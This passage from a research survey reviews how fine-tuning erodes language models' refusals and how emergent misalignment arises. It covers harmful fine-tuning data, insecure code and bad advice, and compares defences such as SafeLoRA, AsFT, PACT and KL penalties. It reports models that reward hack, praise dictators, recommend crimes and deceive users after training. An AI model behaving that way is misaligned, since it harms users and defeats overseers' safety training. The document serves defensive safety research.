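| 100 times as likely | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi, Panda and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. At β = 2, a token whose probability starts at 0.001 has lost 96% of its gradient weight by the time its probability reaches 0.0074. A token that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so it keeps at least 40% of its weight. The limit therefore mainly blocks openings that were very unlikely under the original model, and the rest of the answer can change almost freely.

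They tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose harmful-response rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Harmful-response rate, SFT | Harmful-response rate, constrained | Task score before | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | | |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
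| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On summaries and database queries, the constrained loss learned almost as much as SFT and prevented most of the damage, so it did not protect refusals just by learning less. On mathematics, it prevented a rise of 1.3 points but gained about a quarter less than SFT. There was little damage to prevent in a Gemma model with seven billion weights, because its rate stayed below 3% on all three harmless tasks even with plain SFT.

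Another option is to change the safety training itself. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on extra examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained model's refusals less than the original model's.

### Protecting fifty tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (March 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a method that protects particular tokens wherever they occur. To choose the tokens, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same model before instruction and safety training, using the instruct model's answers to harmful requests. They kept the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most, which include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

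A test of whether the tokens mattered added 5 to the logit of each one while the earlier version wrote its answers. The share of harmful requests that version answered fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Adding 5 to the logits of 50 random tokens instead gave a share of 35.0%. The test used only harmful requests, and a model with such a strong preference for "cannot" might well refuse harmless ones too.

Their method, PACT, adds three times a KL penalty on these 50 tokens to the cross-entropy. When harmful examples get into the data, the penalty has a weakness. The frozen model reads the start of a harmful answer and no longer favours a refusal, so staying close to it protects little. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in the frozen model's predictions from the answer alone, without the user's request. They tested each part of the method by training on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic,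 with harmful examples as 10% of the data. Each row adds a change to the row above. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests:

| Penalty | News accuracy | Harmful-response rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most important ones | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Predictions without the request mixed in | 88.7% | 10.5% |
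| Less of this mixing later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the right tokens helped, but changing the frozen model's input helped about twice as much. With a KL penalty on all training-data tokens, the model still answered most harmful requests. Similarly, the same kind of penalty failed to prevent forgetting in the coding-agent experiment.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on very little harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The run was aggressive, with five passes at a learning rate of 0.00005, and it also lowered the MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. When they trained with LoRA on the same examples, the harmful-response rate was 2.4% and the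 MMLU score was 68.2.

LoRA's protection weakened as the data grew. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests after 200 LoRA steps on instruction data, compared with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Alpaca has no test of its own, so neither comparison shows how much the models had learned when their refusals weakened.

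Conflict between gradients explains only part of the damage. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the harmful-response rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. When they selected examples using another measure of conflict, the rate was 66.7%.

They propose that the model still detects a harmful request but no longer turns that detection into a refusal, and they call this missing step routing. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the scores of refusal words still rose through the network, but those of words that begin a compliant answer rose higher. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" brought back many refusals. In a version with extra safety training, this opening cut the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%.

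Two of their other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words, but that state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the fault lay. The top eigenvalue of the Fisher information in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of fragility, but it may be a result of the lost refusals, because their calculation uses the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which gets larger as the refusal becomes less likely.

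Cao and colleagues tested recognition more directly in November. For each original model they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. They read it at the last token of the request and again just before the answer, after the formatting tokens that hand the turn to the model. The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests as a share of the original model's:

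| Where the probe reads | Refusals weakened (84 models) | Refusals kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, a probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, even in a model that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, however, the harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. Models whose refusals had weakened more showed less separation there (a rank correlation of −0.87), and the requests they went on to answer had moved furthest.

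Some of the drift is unrelated to safety. Separation just before the answer also fell for a probe of request length, to 0.58 where refusals weakened and 0.72 where they did not. On requests from datasets not used to train the probes, the harm probe was less accurate even in the original models, and separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusals had weakened. A probe shows only that the information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the lost refusals.

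Still, the result counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes models forget what is harmful. It also helps explain why a limit on five tokens can have such a large effect, since the change it blocks happens at the start of the answer.

### Projections and safety examples

Two other methods limit the direction in which the weights move. Both need the model's weights from before its instruction and safety training, because the difference between those weights and the finished chat model's weights gives an alignment direction.

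SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts after ordinary LoRA training. If an update differs too much from its projection onto the alignment direction, the method replaces it with the projection. AsFT, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, acts during training by penalising the part of the update that is orthogonal to that direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \,\lVert \Delta W_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

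If an update is (3, 4) and the alignment direction is (1, 0), SafeLoRA would keep (3, 0) and discard (0, 4) at once. AsFT would instead add 16λ to the loss, and how much of the 4 remained after training would depend on the trade-off between this penalty and the task loss.

Yang and colleagues report that moving Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights along the alignment direction barely affected safety, while a small move in a harmful direction destroyed it. They also found that harmful updates are almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But random updates are nearly orthogonal to it too, with a cosine of 0.0085, because most directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. AsFT may therefore work partly by limiting all weight changes, and Yang and colleagues did not include a plain penalty on weight changes among their baselines.

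Wang and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again training on news topics. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the harmful-response rate on HarmBench, in percent:

| Method | Harmless data only | 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.2 / 7.0 | |
| SFT | 90.9 / 8.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| Constrained first tokens | 90.2 / 7.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 89.2 / 8.0 | 91.1 / 95.0 |
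| AsFT | 91.3 / 9.0 | 89.1 / 70.5 |
| PACT | 88.6 / 6.0 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data did little damage to refusals, with plain SFT raising the harmful-response rate by one point. PACT lowered the rate by two points but also reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. The methods differ mainly when the data contain harmful examples, which is a separate problem from accidental damage to refusals.

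Those differences also depend on the model and the settings. In Yang and colleagues' own test on the same task, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 10% harmful examples, the rate was 17.6% with SFT, 5.6% with SafeLoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SafeLoRA did no better than SFT. On school mathematics, SafeLoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals intact but left the model slightly worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning.

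Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada tested SafeLoRA on harmless data in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They compared the most accurate version of each model with SafeLoRA to the most accurate version without it. On school mathematics, SafeLoRA cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered its accuracy by less than a point. On science questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy by 4 points and raised its share of harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%. Qwen3-8B also became less accurate and less safe on the science questions.

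Mixing refusals into the training data is simpler and needs no earlier weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested training data with 0% to 20% harmful examples. Mixing in safety examples lowered the average rate only from 21.5% to 16.2%, while AsFT lowered it to 4.1% at the same accuracy.

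Safety examples seem to work better when a model trains on them after the other fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. These tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and training on ten short refusals had made a reasoning model refuse about half of a set of harmless questions. Safety training can also backfire, as when DPO on pairs of refusals lowered a model's refusal rate.

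### When must safety and capability conflict?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed safety examples and limits on weight changes mathematically. For safety examples, training minimises the loss on the task plus λ times the loss on the safety data. Call the amount by which the task loss exceeds its lowest possible value the capability gap. Chen and colleagues prove that

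$$\text{capability gap} \le \lambda \sum_{x} s(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. Here s(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and the two distributions are those of the answers to x in each dataset. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, so safety examples do not reduce task performance, whatever the value of λ. The corresponding safety gap has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ and other terms that depend on how far the available safety examples differ from the model's original safety training.

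Suppose both datasets consist of the same single prompt, which is answered in 90% of the task examples and 10% of the safety examples. With λ = 1, the best compromise is to answer half the time, which leaves a safety gap and a capability gap of 0.37 each. With λ = 3, the model answers 30% of the time, so the safety gap falls to 0.12 and the capability gap rises to 0.79. The theorem's upper limits on the capability gap are 1.76 for λ = 1 and 5.27 for λ = 3, so the theorem can greatly overstate this gap.

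These results are upper limits, so they can show when a conflict is avoidable but not that one must occur. They also assume that a model can fit the answers to every prompt, however different the two datasets are. In a real model, prompts share the same weights, and in small or heavily pretrained models they also share limited capacity. Under the theory, summaries of conversations and refusals of dangerous requests hardly conflict. Plain SFT still weakens refusals because nothing in its objective protects them.

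The other strategy keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original model. The safety gap can then grow by at most ε times the steepest slope of the safety loss in that region. If g is the gradient of the task loss at the start and K limits its curvature, the task loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{2K}$$

This can hold only if ε is at least ‖g‖/K, the length of the step that achieves it. For a gradient of length 2 and K = 4, a step of length 0.5 lowers the task loss by at least 0.5. If ε is only 0.1, the guaranteed improvement shrinks to 0.18. A tight limit therefore protects safety by restricting learning, unless the task needs only a small change.

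Chen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Their limit on weight changes held back learning more than their safety-data penalty did, and code, which shares few prompts with general instructions, had the smallest capability gap. However, they used general instructions in place of safety data and measured the loss on those instructions, so the experiments do not test refusals.

### Harmful or merely incoherent?

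Almost every rate in these studies depends on the judgments of another language model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how reliable such judgments are. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each, and evaluated them after every pass on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Their main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

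Two of the datasets call for very short answers, either a multiple-choice letter or a true-or-false verdict. Some models trained on them then answered the safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. After training on the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B's apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. SafeLoRA lowered the rate to 18.6%, but it also made the answers more coherent, so part of that drop may have little to do with safety.

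The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. A judge that checks for compliance also gave different results from Llama Guard, because a model can answer a sensitive question without giving harmful details. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes while the compliance rate rose.

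Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes of training and then less common again. By the fifth pass, both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and accuracy on the new task was usually at its highest. A study that stops after one pass could therefore report damage that further training would have reversed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also saw no steady rise in harmful answers with more passes, and suspected that an overfitted model gets worse at everything, including answering harmful requests.

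Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting coherence alongside every safety score. Cao and colleagues' probe can check for weakened refusals without a written answer or a judge. Its readings just before the answer ranked fine-tuned versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the probe can't compare different models. For example, Qwen3-32B kept more separation than some Gemma models whose refusals had weakened less.

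## Why does narrow harmful training data change behaviour broadly?

The main reason seems to be that a general tendency to give harmful answers fits narrow harmful data more easily than a tendency confined to one topic. Cross-entropy on the examples doesn't distinguish between the two, so a model that learns to give bad medical advice may also start to recommend crimes. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals after harmless training because the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that emergent misalignment hardly changed how a model handled openly harmful requests.

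### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because Betley's team picked the eight questions for showing interesting behaviour.

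Two controls narrowed down the cause. One used code without flaws, and the other used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Since the course version contained almost the same tokens, the flawed code alone can't explain the change, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

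That contrast does not appear in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked in 2026 why models don't learn only the narrow behaviour. To get a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, they had to add a KL penalty on changes to its answers about other topics. For weight changes of equal length, the general solution that ordinary training finds had a lower loss on the medical examples than this narrow one, and its loss rose less when they perturbed the weights. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues report in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) that the narrow model readily became broadly misaligned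 after a little more training without the penalty.

An invented model with two weights shows how this can happen. Weight a controls harmful advice in general, and weight b controls harmful medical advice. The score for a harmful answer is −4 + 2a + b on medical questions and −4 + 2a on all others, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. All the training examples are harmful medical answers:

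| Solution | a | b | Length of change | Harmful answer, medical | Harmful answer, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradient descent | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| General only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Medical only | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Medical only, limited to length 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The second, third and fourth rows have the same training loss, so the objective does not distinguish between them. Gradient descent reaches a mostly general solution because each step moves a twice as far as b. A penalty on other topics would hold a at zero and force the model to learn the solution in the fourth row, but once the penalty is removed, every further step again moves a more than b.

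The narrow solution is also more fragile. Rotating the weights by 20 degrees in the worse direction lowers the probability of a harmful medical answer from 0.98 to 0.90 for the general solution and to 0.12 for the narrow one.

These results depend on the assumption that the general weight has twice the effect of the medical one. If the strengths were swapped, plain training would reach 0.98 on medical questions and only 0.08 elsewhere. Training finds a local solution only if that solution requires a smaller change to the weights than the general one, and fitting the examples less tightly doesn't change which solution requires the smaller change.

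### How general is the general solution?

Emergent misalignment is less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset on 822 prompts from real users. Before training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. There was almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

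When Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as programming functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

They also dispute Soligo and colleagues' (2025) finding that different harmful datasets shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The shared direction may therefore be specific to harmful advice, or to conversations that look like requests for advice, rather than common to all harmful behaviour.

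Nadaf looked for the cause in the first training step, using the inner product that predicts how a small step changes other answers. In 69% of question groups, the first step on insecure code raised the odds of misaligned answers to unrelated questions more than the first step on the course version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and ordinary chat data matched the misaligned direction slightly better than insecure code did. The first step alone therefore can't explain why harmful data ends up having such a different effect.

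### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Larger models tended to show a larger effect (r = 0.67). Bad medical advice had a much stronger effect and misaligned all 12 models trained on it. This may be partly because the test covers harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of reckless medical advice.

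In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets. They tried to remove overlap between training and testing by excluding test questions on the subject of the training data. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself produced the effect. But models with the same rate of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could differ widely in what they did wrong, such as deceiving users or giving dangerous instructions, so a single rate is a poor measure of how local a change was.

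In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, a model misaligned by bad financial advice recovered after only 40 good examples and then resisted being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team equalised the lengths, further bad advice misaligned the model again. They also found no consistent sudden shift in the weights that matched the change in behaviour.

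### Defences and what they cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared four defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence should let the model learn the narrow behaviour it is being trained on but stop that behaviour from spreading to other tasks.

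The KL penalty was applied to the training examples with a weight of 0.1. The feature-space penalty, LDIFS, grows with the squared distance between the activations of the new model and the original. SafeLoRA projects the weight changes after training, and interleaving adds ordinary, safe examples equal to 5% of the dataset.

To measure the cost on harmless tasks, they used arithmetic with swapped symbols (for instance, "+" means multiply) and reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The first two columns average the four harmful datasets, and the arithmetic column averages three sets of swaps. All figures are percentages:

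| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the trained topic | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Plain SFT | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 43.9 |

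The KL penalty reduced misalignment the most, but it almost halved the narrow behaviour and kept the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. These effects are stronger than the blended target predicts, since a weight of 0.1 lowers the target only slightly. Slow learning or the relative scaling of the two terms may explain this. The model still learned Faroese without trouble with the penalty, so the penalty does not block everything unfamiliar.

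Interleaving was nearly as effective and did not measurably reduce learning, but on average 18.5% of answers to general questions were incoherent. That is about the same as with plain SFT, whereas the KL penalty reduced the rate to 1.3%. The source of the added examples seems to affect coherence. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 7.4% of answers were incoherent with ordinary interleaving and 1.8% with an on-policy version, which uses text the model generated itself. About 5% were misaligned in both cases. These are single runs, but they fit the evidence that training on a model's own text changes the model less.

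Stronger KL penalties reduce misalignment but also lower task accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes an experiment in distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 5 cut misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6% and task accuracy from 99.2% to 87.6%. Corridor regularization, which penalises only larger fluctuations along one internal direction, left 6.5% of answers misaligned at 99.9% accuracy.

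Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, apply a similar idea to 20 internal features that they had shown to control misaligned behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a feature whose activation z rises with misalignment, the added loss is

$$\lambda \,\max(0,\; z - z_{\text{base}})^2$$

The penalty is zero if the activation falls below its original value. For features whose activation falls with misalignment, the sign is reversed. Across six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while harmful answers on the trained topic fell by only 4%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. At comparable levels of learning, the penalty prevented more misalignment than a KL penalty did.

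An intervention against broad misalignment can also remove the trained task if it targets the wrong thing. Nadaf identified internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them from the model's activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer gave bad advice on the trained topic either. Keeping the weight updates out of the same directions had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

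### Reinforcement learning

On-policy training usually causes less forgetting, but it can still produce emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the effect with RL in an environment that allowed reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored). Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned on other tests, on average across four or five runs per condition.

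Fixing the flaws reduced the effect, and so did inoculation prompting, which asks for the undesired behaviour in the training prompts. The usual explanation is that bad behaviour implies less about how the model should act in general when the prompt asked for it. Training the model beforehand on synthetic documents meant to change its beliefs about reward hacking did not reduce the effect, although tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended beliefs.

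The defences can interfere with learning harmless tasks in RL too. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmless school mathematics with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 it reached 88%, and with a weight of 1 it ended at 61%, below its starting point. Inoculation prompting and interleaving reduced accuracy little or not at all. Preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights need not learn it, left accuracy at 66% at low strength and cut it to 38% at high strength.

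RL can also make a model more resistant to this broad change. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model first trained by RL to show beneficial traits still learned to give bad medical advice, but its behaviour on other topics deteriorated much less than that of the same model without this training.

### Do smaller or fewer steps prevent it?

They can delay the effect of training on insecure code until after the model has learned the task, so stopping training early enough avoids most of it. They have not worked for bad medical advice.

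Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. These copies had already learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 75% in every run. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service offers no intermediate copies, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment scores between the models trained on insecure and secure code shrank by 76.5%. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the learning on average, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned.

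In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some falling smoothly and others rising and falling in cycles. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower loss. This suggests that a model trained with gentler settings resembles one trained with stronger settings but stopped earlier. The GPT-4o result is compatible with that, because a model can write insecure code almost every time while its training loss can still fall further.

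A low learning rate does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment either. Domingues and colleagues found it after a single pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate that Kaczér and colleagues used. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu suppressed misalignment with a targeted penalty, but when they trained for more passes, it gradually returned at every penalty strength they tried, apparently through internal features that the penalty did not cover.

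Stopping training early may also leave a change that ordinary questions don't reveal. Under adversarial prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, but their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version.
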